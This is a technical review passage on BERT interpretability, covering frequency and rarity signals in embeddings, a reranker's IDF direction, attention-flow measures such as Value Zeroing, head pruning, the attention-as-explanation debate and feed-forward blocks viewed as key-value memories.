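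Kobayashi and colleagues removed a bias vector from the prediction head that favoured common words. Its effect is indirect evidence that the word table encodes word frequency. The head adds the dot product of this vector and each word's entry in the table to that word's score, so the bias can favour common words only if their entries differ systematically from those of rare words.

Distances in the embedding table also vary with token frequency. Conti and colleagues sorted tokens into ten frequency bands, took up to 50 sentences per band, and replaced one token in each sentence with its nearest neighbour. The embedding moved further when the token was rarer. They suggest that common words have closer substitutes and that BERT represents rare words less well.

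### Editing rarity in a search reranker

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, located the rarity signal more precisely and tested whether a model uses it. They studied a 12-layer reranker based on MiniLM, a smaller relative of BERT. The reranker reads a query and a document together and scores the document's relevance from the final [CLS] vector.

They split the model's word table $W$ with singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

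$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

In each pattern, $v_i$ is a direction in the vector space, $u_i$ holds one number along that direction for every vocabulary entry, and $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's strength. For the strongest pattern, the numbers in $u_1$ had a correlation of −0.71 with IDF. The sign is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of $u_1$ and $v_1$ together leaves the table unchanged. The squared correlation is about 0.51, so one number per entry accounts for roughly half of the variation in IDF.

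To edit a word's rarity, Lu and colleagues multiplied its entry in $u_1$ by a factor $s$. For the word's row $w_t$, this amounts to

$$w_t' = w_t + (s - 1)\,\sigma_1\, u_1[t]\, v_1$$

They then made two artificial documents for each query. For "computer science department number", the documents were "computer computer computer" and "science science science". When they edited the row for "computer" towards higher IDF, the "computer" document's score rose more than the "science" document's. Editing towards lower IDF had the opposite effect, with small reversals at some scales. An attention head in layer 11 that carries query information to [CLS] also gave the edited word more attention when its IDF went up and less when it went down.

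This is stronger evidence than a regression, because the score changed when the vector did. But the edits are large. The paper's illustration uses a factor of −10, which shifts the component by 11 times its original size, and the experiment used scales up to 40. The query and the document also share the edited row, so the edit may change both how strongly the two copies of "computer" match and how much weight the match gets. Lu and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.14, between $u_1$ and the matching signal, but they measured it without edits. Repeating the experiment with an equally large edit along another singular vector would help separate the two effects.

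Lu and colleagues also tried the edit as a defence. They collected 17,537 cases in which inserting an offensive word had raised a document's score. After the edit, the model ranked the document with the inserted word below the original in 80% of cases. One setting used a scaling factor of 1,200. At that scale, the normalisation that follows the lookup would shrink everything else in the vector to almost nothing. The model might then be unable to tell which word it was, in which case the lower ranking may have little to do with rarity.

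### Rebuilding the reranker's scores

BM25, a classic ranking formula, multiplies each query word's IDF by a measure of how often the word occurs in the document, then adds up the results. Lu and colleagues tested whether the reranker does something similar. In place of word counts they used attention. They had identified 13 heads in layers 1 to 9 that attend from a query word to the same word, or similar words, in the document. The matching score $M_i$ is a weighted sum of the attention that query token $q_i$ pays to the document through these heads. A linear regression then predicted the model's relevance score:

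$$\text{score} \approx d + \sum_i \left(-a_i\, u_1[q_i] + b_i\, M_i - c_i\, u_1[q_i]\, M_i\right)$$

The last term plays the role of BM25's product of rarity and frequency. For queries of up to five tokens, the predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the real scores on held-out data, compared with 0.42 for BM25. A correlation of 0.82 means that the predictions account for about two thirds of the variance in the real scores. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) cites the correlation as 0.80.

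Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 12 other datasets, fitting a separate regression for each query length. The table gives medians. NDCG@10 measures how well a method ranks the top ten documents, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Correlation with the reranker's scores | Rank correlation | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | | | 0.50 |
| Rebuilt formula | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
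| Random features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The formula follows the reranker's scores far more closely than BM25 does, yet ranks documents less well than either.

Little of this correlation can safely be attributed to the embedding stage, because the regression uses attention weights that the model computed over nine layers, and those weights reflect a good deal of processing. Refitting the formula without the two terms that contain $u_1$ would show how much the rarity signal adds. Lu and colleagues also contradict themselves about the matching heads. They write in the main text that attention to a matched word falls as irrelevant sentences lengthen the document, but report in their appendix that it rises.

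Vast and colleagues caution that studies like this one usually cover a single model and dataset. In their comparison of three rerankers, the MiniLM model seemed to rely on signals that a document is not relevant, while the two built on BERT-base and BERT-large relied on signals that it is. The formula may not carry over to those models without refitting.

### Position and segment

If every token gets the same position vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same final [CLS] vector. Comparing a model's accuracy with and without distinct positions therefore shows how much a task depends on word order.

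There are several ways to disrupt word order, and they test different things. Shuffling the position numbers among the words has the same effect as shuffling the words, because both give BERT the same kind of scrambled word-position pairs. This measures sensitivity to the wrong order, using only position vectors BERT was trained with. Setting the position vectors to zero removes order but gives BERT inputs unlike any in its training. If zeroing does much more damage than shuffling, the unfamiliar inputs may be responsible. In both cases, it is best to leave the position vectors of [CLS] and [SEP] unchanged so that only the words lose their order.

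*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Lin and colleagues in which BERT discarded much of the position information after layer 3. The position vectors can still be important, because attention in the early layers can use them to determine which words to combine, and later layers can work with the result.

Segment vectors help distinguish tokens only when the input has two texts, because every token in a single text gets the same one. With a pair, an investigator can swap the two segment labels or give every token the first label, then measure how much the output changes. If it changes little, the task may not require separating the texts, or the model may be using [SEP] to locate the boundary instead.

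The segment labels need checking before any such test. *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, gives the second label to the [SEP] between question and text, but BERT's convention is to give that token the first label, like the question.

### How long a word stays recoverable

Brunner and colleagues tested whether a hidden state still reveals which token it started from. They ran 408 examples, 21,723 tokens in all, through pretrained BERT-base. For each layer they trained a map $\hat{g}_l$ from the hidden state $e_i^l$ back to the token's input vector, which is the sum of its word, position and segment vectors. They then looked for the nearest match among the input vectors of the same example:

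$$\hat{c}_l(e_i^l) = \mathrm{NN}\left(\hat{g}_l(e_i^l)\right)$$

Without a trained map, hidden states stayed close to their input vectors up to layer 4, and then the share matched to the correct input vector fell steadily. With a linear map and cosine distance, 93% were still matched correctly at layer 12. A network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did almost the same, so a linear map is enough for this matching.

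The test is easier than it sounds because the lookup chose among only the 26 to 92 tokens in each example, instead of the full vocabulary of 30,522. The target also includes the position vector, which is different for every token in an example, so a map that recovered only position would get every match right. Brunner and colleagues argue that position can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues found that much of the position information disappears after layer 3. That argument is indirect, and a stricter test would use the word vector alone as the target and search the whole vocabulary.

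The maps also show that the encoding of a word changes with depth. A map trained on layer 1 identifies fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, but one trained on layer 12 works at those layers and does even better on most earlier ones. This is probably because early layers encode the word in several directions, only some of which persist to the last layer.

A word can be recoverable from its vector without dominating it. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure how sensitive a hidden state is to each input token. The median share for the token at the hidden state's own position was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. An equal split would give each token about 2%, so the original word still counts for more than most. But by the last two layers, another token had the largest share in 30% of cases.

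Conti and colleagues compared the hidden state of the word "ashamed" with the word table at each layer. "Ashamed" remained the nearest word through layer 9. At layer 10, [SEP] was nearest, and at layers 11 and 12 "ashamed" was no longer among the five nearest entries. At layer 12, those were [SEP], "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". They conclude that such late hidden states cannot be interpreted in terms of the embedding.

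This seems to contradict the 93% figure, but Conti and colleagues used no trained map. A hidden state can move away from the word table's vectors and still encode the word. Fine-tuning may also have removed the word from their model. A list of nearest words cannot distinguish these two explanations, but training a map on layer 12 of that model would.

### Following a small change through the layers

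Conti and colleagues also measured how a small change in the input affects later layers. In 500 film reviews, they replaced tokens with their nearest neighbours in the word table and kept the five replacements per review that changed the embedding least. Most of these were punctuation marks and numbers. They computed the distance between the original and altered reviews at every layer. The distance grew with depth but fell at the last layer, and they attribute the fall to fine-tuning.

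They take the stability of the early layers as support for using those layers to explain the model, but I think the support is weak. At layer 0, only one row differs between the two versions. Attention then spreads the difference to other rows, so the total distance can grow even if no single row changes much. The hidden states may also differ in length from layer to layer, and the raw distance isn't adjusted for that.

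The prediction can stay the same even when the distance is large. An investigator should record the sentiment score for both versions alongside the distances, and test words such as "awful" as well as commas.

### Attribution "at the embedding layer"

Attribution libraries can compute scores at the embedding layer. These scores measure how the final prediction responds to the vectors the embedding stage produces, but they are easy to mistake for a measure of what the stage itself does.

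Captum demonstrates this on a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. The question is "What is important to us?", and the text is "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." Integrated gradients starts from a baseline in which padding tokens replace the words, moves the layer-0 vectors gradually to their real values, and adds up the effect on the answer score. That score comes from the answer-span head, so every gradient passes through all 12 layers. For the start of the answer, Captum reports the most weight on "what" and "important" in the question.

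The embedding stage gives "what" the same vector in every question that has the word in the same position, so it doesn't determine that the word matters for this answer. Retraining only the 12 layers would change the attributions without changing the embedding stage or its output.

The tutorial also computes separate attributions for word, position and segment vectors. For the prediction of where the answer ends, the token "kinds" scores 0.85 for its position vector and 0.49 for its word vector. The code rescales each set of scores separately, so comparing them can't show that position matters more. The baselines also affect the results. The segment baseline gives every token the first segment label, so tokens that already have that label get a segment attribution of exactly zero, however the model uses them.

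### Zeros, word pieces and the shared table

Replacing a vector with zeros also changes the scale of the vectors added to it, because layer normalisation rescales their sum. Suppose the components of a word vector have a standard deviation of 4, those of a position vector have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 4.1, so normalisation shrinks the position part's standard deviation to 0.24. If we set the word vector to zero, the position part's standard deviation is 1 after normalisation, so the test removes the word but also makes the position part about four times as large.

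Replacing a token with another real token avoids such unfamiliar vectors, which is why Conti and colleagues use nearest neighbours. The replacement can still change the sentence's meaning. Swapping "ashamed" for "proud" in a review could reverse its sentiment, so someone should read the altered sentences before drawing conclusions from them.

Many rare words have no row of their own in the embedding matrix because BERT splits them into word pieces. For example, "empower" becomes "em" and "##power", and the neighbours of "em" reveal little about "empower". Splitting also complicates a frequency regression, because a piece can be common even when the whole word is rare. Reporting results separately for whole words and split words shows whether splitting accounts for the result.

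Finally, because the masked-word head shares the word table with the embedding stage, editing the table can change the output directly. In "my dog is [MASK]", editing the row for "hairy" changes no hidden state, because "hairy" isn't in the input, but it still changes the score for "hairy" and therefore every word's probability. Lu and colleagues' reranker has no masked-word head, so their edits avoid this problem. In a model that has one, the problem can be avoided by editing a separate copy of the table that only the embedding stage uses.

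## Measuring what attention moves between tokens

In "my dog is [MASK]", the vector for [MASK] starts with no information about the dog, and only attention can bring it in. How much a token passes on depends on its attention weight, the vector that weight multiplies, and how the rest of the layer transforms the result. Heat maps of the weights are a common way to explain BERT because the software can return the weights on request, but they leave out the other two factors. Three newer measures include all three, and they can change which token appears to matter.

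### From weights to whole layers

Row $t$ of a head's table contains the raw weights $\alpha^j_{t,u}$ that token $t$ gives to each token $u$ in head $j$. To get scores per word, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, add up the weights that go to a word's pieces and average the weights that come from them, so each row still adds up to 1.

The second measure adds the vector. Each head multiplies a token's value by its own 64 rows of the output matrix, written here as $W^O_j$, before the result joins the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the whole contribution:

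$$f_j(x_u) = (x_u W^V_j + b^V_j)\,W^O_j, \qquad \text{contribution of } u \text{ to } t = \lVert \alpha^j_{t,u}\, f_j(x_u) \rVert$$

Suppose that a head working on [MASK] gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and "dog" a weight of 0.2. If the transformed vector for [SEP] has length 0.1 and the one for "dog" has length 2, [SEP] moves 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and "dog" moves 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The heat map shows [SEP] as four times as strong as "dog", but "dog" contributes five times as much. (These numbers are invented.)

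Lengths can also mislead because they ignore direction. If "dog" and "is" contribute vectors of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions, both get a high score even though their contributions to [MASK] cancel out. A smaller problem is that this measure includes part of the value bias in every token's score, although the bias doesn't depend on the attention weights.

The third measure covers the rest of the attention block. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, hold the standard deviation of the normalisation at its computed value, $\sigma_t$, just as the four-term split does. They subtract each part's own mean instead of moving the means into a bias term:

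$$N_t(v) = g \odot \frac{v - m(v)}{\sigma_t}$$

The block's output, apart from learned offsets that belong to no token, then has one part from other tokens and one from the token itself:

$$\mathrm{other}_t = N_t\Big(\sum_{u \neq t}\sum_{j=1}^{12} \alpha^j_{t,u} f_j(x_u)\Big), \qquad \mathrm{own}_t = N_t\Big(x_t + \sum_{j=1}^{12} \alpha^j_{t,t} f_j(x_t)\Big)$$

The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths:

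$$r_t = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{other}_t \rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{other}_t \rVert + \lVert \mathrm{own}_t \rVert}$$

In the same example, suppose [MASK] has a residual vector of length 2 and the two contributions point the same way. Ignoring normalisation, the ratio is 0.48 / 2.48, or 19%. The weights alone would give 100%, because this head assigns no weight to [MASK] itself.

None of these measures includes the feed-forward block. Value Zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, does. For each layer, take the normal input and compute the queries, keys and attention weights as usual. Set one token's value vector to zero in all twelve heads, run the rest of the layer, and compare each token's new output $z_t^{\neg u}$ with the original $z_t$:

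$$C_{t,u} = 1 - \frac{z_t^{\neg u} \cdot z_t}{\lVert z_t^{\neg u} \rVert\, \lVert z_t \rVert}$$

The method then repeats this with the next token and divides each row by its sum. Zeroing only a token's value vector doesn't change the attention weights, whereas deleting the token from the input would, because it would change the queries and keys.

For small changes, cosine distance grows with the square of the change, so the scores are not shares of information. The contributions of 0.4 and 0.08 differ by a factor of 5, but if they were at right angles to each other and to the rest of a vector of length 2, their scores would differ by a factor of about 25. The ranking of the tokens is safer to interpret than the differences between their scores.

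### Why heavy attention to [SEP] can do almost nothing

Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. Most passages were 128 tokens long and contained [SEP] twice, so if attention were spread evenly, the two copies together would receive about 1/64 of it.

Clark and colleagues suggest that a head's attention goes to [SEP] when the head's usual function doesn't apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. They doubted that [SEP] gathers a summary of the text for other tokens to use, because in the heads that attend heavily to [SEP], [SEP] gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP].

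"What Does BERT Look At?" also measures how sensitive the masked-word loss is to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for the weights on [SEP] become very small, so giving [SEP] slightly more or less weight barely changes the output.

The vector lengths explain how this is possible. Kobayashi and colleagues used 992 passages that Clark's team had prepared and found that the transformed vectors for [SEP] are short where the attention weights are large, so [SEP] contributes little. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

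These two findings are less independent than they look. The gradient for a weight is the dot product of the transformed vector with the gradient at the head's output,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha^j_{t,u}} = f_j(x_u) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial o^j_t}, \qquad o^j_t = \sum_u \alpha^j_{t,u} f_j(x_u)$$

so a short vector tends to produce a small gradient whatever the reason for its length.

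This also doesn't mean that [SEP] can be deleted safely. The gradient describes a change to one attention weight with all the others fixed, but softmax weights must sum to 1, so deleting [SEP] would shift its weight to other tokens. The vector for [SEP] adds almost nothing to the head's output, and the weight on it keeps that output small by leaving less for other tokens. Without [SEP], the head in the example would give "dog" all of its attention, and the contribution of "dog" would rise from 0.4 to 2.

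Frequent words also tend to have shorter transformed vectors than rare words. Averaging over all heads, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its transformed vector, but only 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight. A heat map of raw weights would miss most of this difference between common and rare words.

### How much mixing remains after the residual connection

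For the 2021 study, the same group fed BERT-base Wikipedia passages with some tokens masked. For every token and layer, they computed the share that comes from other tokens, using measures of increasing scope.

| What the measure includes | Average share from other tokens (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 85.2 |
| Lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3 |
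| Lengths, with the residual connection and layer normalisation | 18.8 |

Most of the drop comes from the residual connection, because the vector it passes on is much longer than the one attention adds. Earlier work assumed that the residual connection and attention contribute equally, which gives 48.6%. Kobayashi and colleagues show that this assumption overstates the mixing. The 18.8% is an average, and individual values range from 1.3% to 61.3%.

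Tokens that need context, such as [MASK], receive more of it. In the middle and later layers, the ratio for [MASK] is 19 to 30%, compared with 15 to 20% overall. The ratio also varies with model size, averaging 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large.

These results have some support across training runs, whereas the shares from the four-term split come from a single pretrained BERT. Most of the findings held across BERT-base models trained with 25 seeds and across other model sizes. One exception was a tendency for frequent words to take in more context than rare ones, which was stronger in BERT-large but disappeared or reversed in the smaller models.

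Attention can be important even when the ratio is only 19%. Mohebbi and colleagues correctly object that the ratio counts the residual vector as the token's own information, although after the first layer that vector already contains context from earlier layers. As a rough illustration, if every layer replaced 18.8% of a vector with material from other tokens, only $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, of the original would remain after 12 layers. This calculation treats lengths as if they were proportions and leaves out the feed-forward blocks, but small amounts of mixing in each layer are compatible with a final vector that consists mostly of context.

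### Testing Value Zeroing on grammatical cues

No one knows exactly how much each token contributes to a hidden state, so Mohebbi and colleagues used sentences where the answer should be obvious. They took them from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the choice between "do" and "does" depends on "pictures", the cue word. The test covered three kinds of agreement (subject with verb, determiner with noun, and reflexive pronoun with its antecedent). They used half of the 4,276 examples for fine-tuning and half for evaluation. Pretrained BERT chose the right word in 96% of cases and fine-tuned BERT in 99%, so the model must be getting the information it needs from other tokens in the sentence.

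Each measure's score was the total share of its [MASK] row that fell on the cue words. Value Zeroing gave the cues a higher share than the other context-mixing measures did in every layer. Raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Vector lengths did much better than raw weights, but once the residual connection and normalisation were included, the cues seemed to play almost no part.

This last result is partly due to how the measures treat the residual vector. The third measure assigns the whole residual vector to [MASK], which leaves the cue only a small share of the row. Value Zeroing never removes the residual vector, so that vector doesn't reduce the cue's share. Dropping the [MASK] entry from every row before normalising would make the comparison fairer.

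The second test checked whether the layers where a measure gives the cue a high score are also the layers where a probe best predicts from the [MASK] vector whether the cue is singular or plural. The third test replaced each input token with an unknown-word token, recorded how far the probability of the right verb form fell, and compared that fall with each measure's scores combined across layers.

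| Measure | Correlation with probing, pretrained / fine-tuned | Correlation with effect of removing a token, pretrained / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| With residual and normalisation | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Value Zeroing scores highest in both columns, but the first column is computed from only about a dozen layers, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 means little. That column also compares the information present at a layer with the information mixed in at that layer, which can differ. If a head brought in the cue's number at layer 4, a probe can still find it at layer 9, where a good measure of mixing should show nothing.

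The second column is closer to what a user wants to know. Value Zeroing has the highest rank correlation there, but it is only 0.31, so its ordering of the tokens still differs a great deal from the order of their effects on the prediction. In one example, where the cue was "pictures", it did identify the word whose removal lowered the probability most, by 0.99. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses Value Zeroing as a first step in tracing which of several cue words shapes a target word's vector.

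Zeroing a token's value vector also removes part of the value bias, so a token with a large attention weight can get a nonzero score even if its value vector contains nothing specific to that token. Replacing the vector with an average value vector instead of zeros would show how much this matters.

### What single heads do

Clark and colleagues looked for heads with a recognisable function. The simplest attend to neighbouring tokens. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, give more than half of their attention to the previous token on average. Five heads, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, do the same for the next token. Most heads give little attention to the current token.

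To find attention heads that track syntax, "What Does BERT Look At?" treats each head as a classifier that needs no training. For a given word, the classifier's output is the other word that gets the most attention. The paper compares these outputs with human annotations of newspaper sentences, and with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next one.

| Relation | Layer and head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed-distance baseline (%) |
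|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessor to the thing possessed | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition to its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject to its verb | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifier to its noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Each row shows the best of 144 heads, which inflates the results slightly, but luck can't explain a 47-point lead over the baseline on direct objects. For noun modifiers, the best head is 70.4% accurate, barely above the 70.2% baseline from always picking the next word.

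No single attention head finds syntactic relations in general. To measure how much syntax the heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on the attention weights of all the heads, along with separate word vectors. The classifier attached 77% of words to the right parent in the sentence's grammatical structure.

Head 5-4, which links mentions of the same person or thing, is the closest thing to a head for repeated tokens. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for always choosing the nearest earlier mention with the same main word and 69% for a simple rule-based system. The head therefore does more than match identical words, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it also matches synonyms. Lu and colleagues' search reranker has heads that match query words to the document more directly.

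All of these roles describe where a head puts its attention weight. The determiner head may attend to the right noun 94% of the time and still move only a short vector, or one that later layers don't use. Measuring the vector lengths for the same heads would show whether the vectors are short. Finding out whether later layers use them requires changing the head and checking how the output changes.

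### What pruning heads showed

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads one at a time from a BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, the sentence-pair task. They multiplied the head's output by zero and measured accuracy again. Removing one head usually made little difference to accuracy and sometimes raised it. They then kept only the best head in a layer and removed the other eleven. The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.10% to a loss of 0.96%, depending on the layer, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

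That experiment left the other eleven layers intact. To prune across the whole model, Michel and colleagues gave each head a score for how much the loss $L$ would respond to a small change in the head's strength:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| A_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial A_h(x)} \right|$$

Here $A_h(x)$ is the head's output for input $x$. Removing up to 40% of the heads, starting with the lowest-scoring, caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. Removing more made accuracy drop sharply.

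A head that can be removed without harm may still move useful information, if other heads move the same information. For example, if two heads both carry the subject's number to the verb, removing either one alone would leave the prediction intact, but removing both might ruin it. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) found a limited set of attention patterns repeated across heads, which fits this explanation. They also found that disabling certain heads improved the performance of fine-tuned models.

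In their 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues offer another explanation: the residual connection and normalisation reduce what attention contributes, so losing some of it does little harm. But the sharp drop after 40% shows that BERT still needs most of its heads, even if their contribution is small next to the residual vector. A test on MNLI also shows only which heads that task needs, so a head that matters for finding names could look useless.

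### Do attention weights explain predictions?

The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions began with networks older than BERT. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied LSTMs, which read a text word by word and carry a running state. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the states to produce one vector for the classifier. Jain and Wallace argued that if the attention weights explained the prediction, very different weights should give a different prediction.

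They searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as far as possible from the real ones that left the output almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\; \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \lvert \hat{y}_k(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}_k(\alpha) \rvert \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of weights are and can't exceed 0.69. For many texts, the JSD between the original weights and the alternatives found by the search was close to that limit. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but both gave the same prediction of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive.

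In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that no actual model produces such weights, because Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text without changing the parameters that compute attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter also replaced the learned weights with equal ones and found that performance hardly changed on some of the datasets. On one news dataset, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) fell from 0.964 to 0.960. Such a dataset can't test whether attention explains a model's predictions, because the model performs about as well without learned attention weights.

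Their best evidence comes from reusing the LSTM's attention weights in a different model. They trained a simple network that looks at each word without its context and averages the results using weights fixed in advance. If the LSTM's attention were arbitrary, it should not help this network. The table gives F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
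|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network scored higher with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets, though by less than a point on short reviews. The last row uses weights from models that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The simple network did much worse with those weights, except on the anaemia records. The LSTM's learned weights evidently pick out words that matter for the task.

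That still doesn't show that the LSTM's own prediction depended on them. A list of useful words compiled by a person would also help the simple network, without revealing anything about how the LSTM works. The last row also includes a concession that models with quite different attention can make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants one faithful account of a prediction. They defend attention more as a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to people, than as a faithful one.

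*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) has the most telling experiment for the sceptics, because it directly tests whether a model's decision depends on the items it attends to most, without making up new attention weights. Serrano and Smith removed items from the attention layer of trained text classifiers, starting with the highest weight, rescaled the remaining weights, and counted the removals needed to change the decision. Removing the top item alone usually didn't change it, even in models that typically attend over ten or fewer sentences. Removing items in order of attention took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking them by the gradient of the decision took fewer still for more than half of the test texts in 10 of 16 models. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

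Whether attention is faithful also depends on the model. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) describes LSTMs with more diverse hidden states, in which shuffling the attention weights changes the output significantly and removing the top-weighted items changes the decision much sooner. Jain and Wallace's results fit this. For long film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 with an LSTM and 0.65 with a simple encoder that keeps each word separate. They suspect that each LSTM state mixes information from many words, so the weight on a state doesn't apply to a single word.

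Each of BERT's twelve layers mixes information between tokens. Brunner and colleagues found that by the last two layers, another token often influences a hidden state more than the token at its own position. A heat map for [CLS] in layer 12 therefore shows weights on mixtures of tokens, each labelled with only the input token at that position. Attention from [CLS] in that layer is also broad. Clark and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.89, equivalent to equal weights on about 49 tokens.

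The newer measures settle part of the dispute for BERT. The [SEP] results show directly in BERT, rather than by analogy with LSTMs, that a large attention weight does not imply a large transfer. Vector lengths and Value Zeroing are better than raw weights for identifying which tokens contributed to a given vector at a given layer.

These measures don't show whether the prediction used the information that attention moved. A head could bring the gender of a name into the [CLS] vector, and every measure here would record the transfer, even if the classifier ignored it. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, expected the wider debate about attention as explanation to continue for some time. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that part of this debate is unnecessary, because attribution methods are already designed to score input words by their importance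 to a prediction, and anyone who prefers attention for that purpose needs to justify the choice.

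## Examining feed-forward blocks and layer normalisation

After attention has moved information about "dog" into the vector for [MASK], the feed-forward block transforms that vector without using any other token. The four-term split treats each block's output as a single vector. An investigator can instead study the block's 3,072 hidden units individually, or trace how the block changes each input token's influence. Either way, the investigator must account for layer normalisation, which follows the block and undoes part of its effect.

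### A block as 3,072 detectors

The block's first matrix, $W_1$, has 3,072 columns, and its second, $W_2$, has 3,072 rows. Pair them up, so that $\mathbf{k}_i$ is column $i$ of $W_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is row $i$ of $W_2$. The block's output for a token is then

$$\mathrm{FF}(y_t) = b_2 + \sum_{i=1}^{3072} n_i\,\mathbf{v}_i, \qquad n_i = \mathrm{GELU}(y_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_i + b_{1,i})$$

Each hidden unit works as a detector. The dot product measures how well the token's vector matches $\mathbf{k}_i$. A good match gives a large activation $n_i$, and the unit adds $n_i\mathbf{v}_i$ to the token's vector. $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed parameter, so only the amount added varies with the input. BERT-base has 36,864 detectors.

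Researchers call $\mathbf{k}_i$ a key and $\mathbf{v}_i$ a value, by analogy with a memory that returns a stored value when a query matches its key. (These are not the keys and values of attention.) *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives this formula and describes the block as a possible module for retrieving knowledge. The formula only rearranges the computation, so it holds for any block of this shape, whether or not its detectors respond to anything a person could name.

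The first evidence that detectors respond to recognisable patterns came from a 16-layer decoder, which predicts the next word. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled ten detectors per layer, found the 25 training texts that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every detector, and the patterns covered 65 to 80% of the texts. One detector in layer 13 responded to texts that break off in the middle of a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Detectors in layers 1 to 9 responded mostly to surface features such as a shared last word, while those in higher layers responded more often to topics.

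The detectors' output vectors were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each $\mathbf{v}_i$ by the output word table and compared the highest-scoring word with the word that followed the text that activated the detector most strongly. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers and matched in at most about 3.5% of cases in later layers. These later matches were rare but far more frequent than the 0.0004% expected by chance. In at least 68% of examples, the highest-scoring word for a layer's combined output differed from that of every individual detector in the layer.

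Findings about the decoder need to be tested separately in BERT, because a BERT detector receives context from both sides and, at a [MASK] token, would have to promote the hidden word rather than the next one. The decoder also used ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, so 50 to 90% of its detectors contributed nothing for a typical text. BERT uses GELU, which turns negative inputs into small negative values, down to about −0.17. Nearly every BERT detector therefore contributes a little, and counting active detectors requires choosing a threshold.

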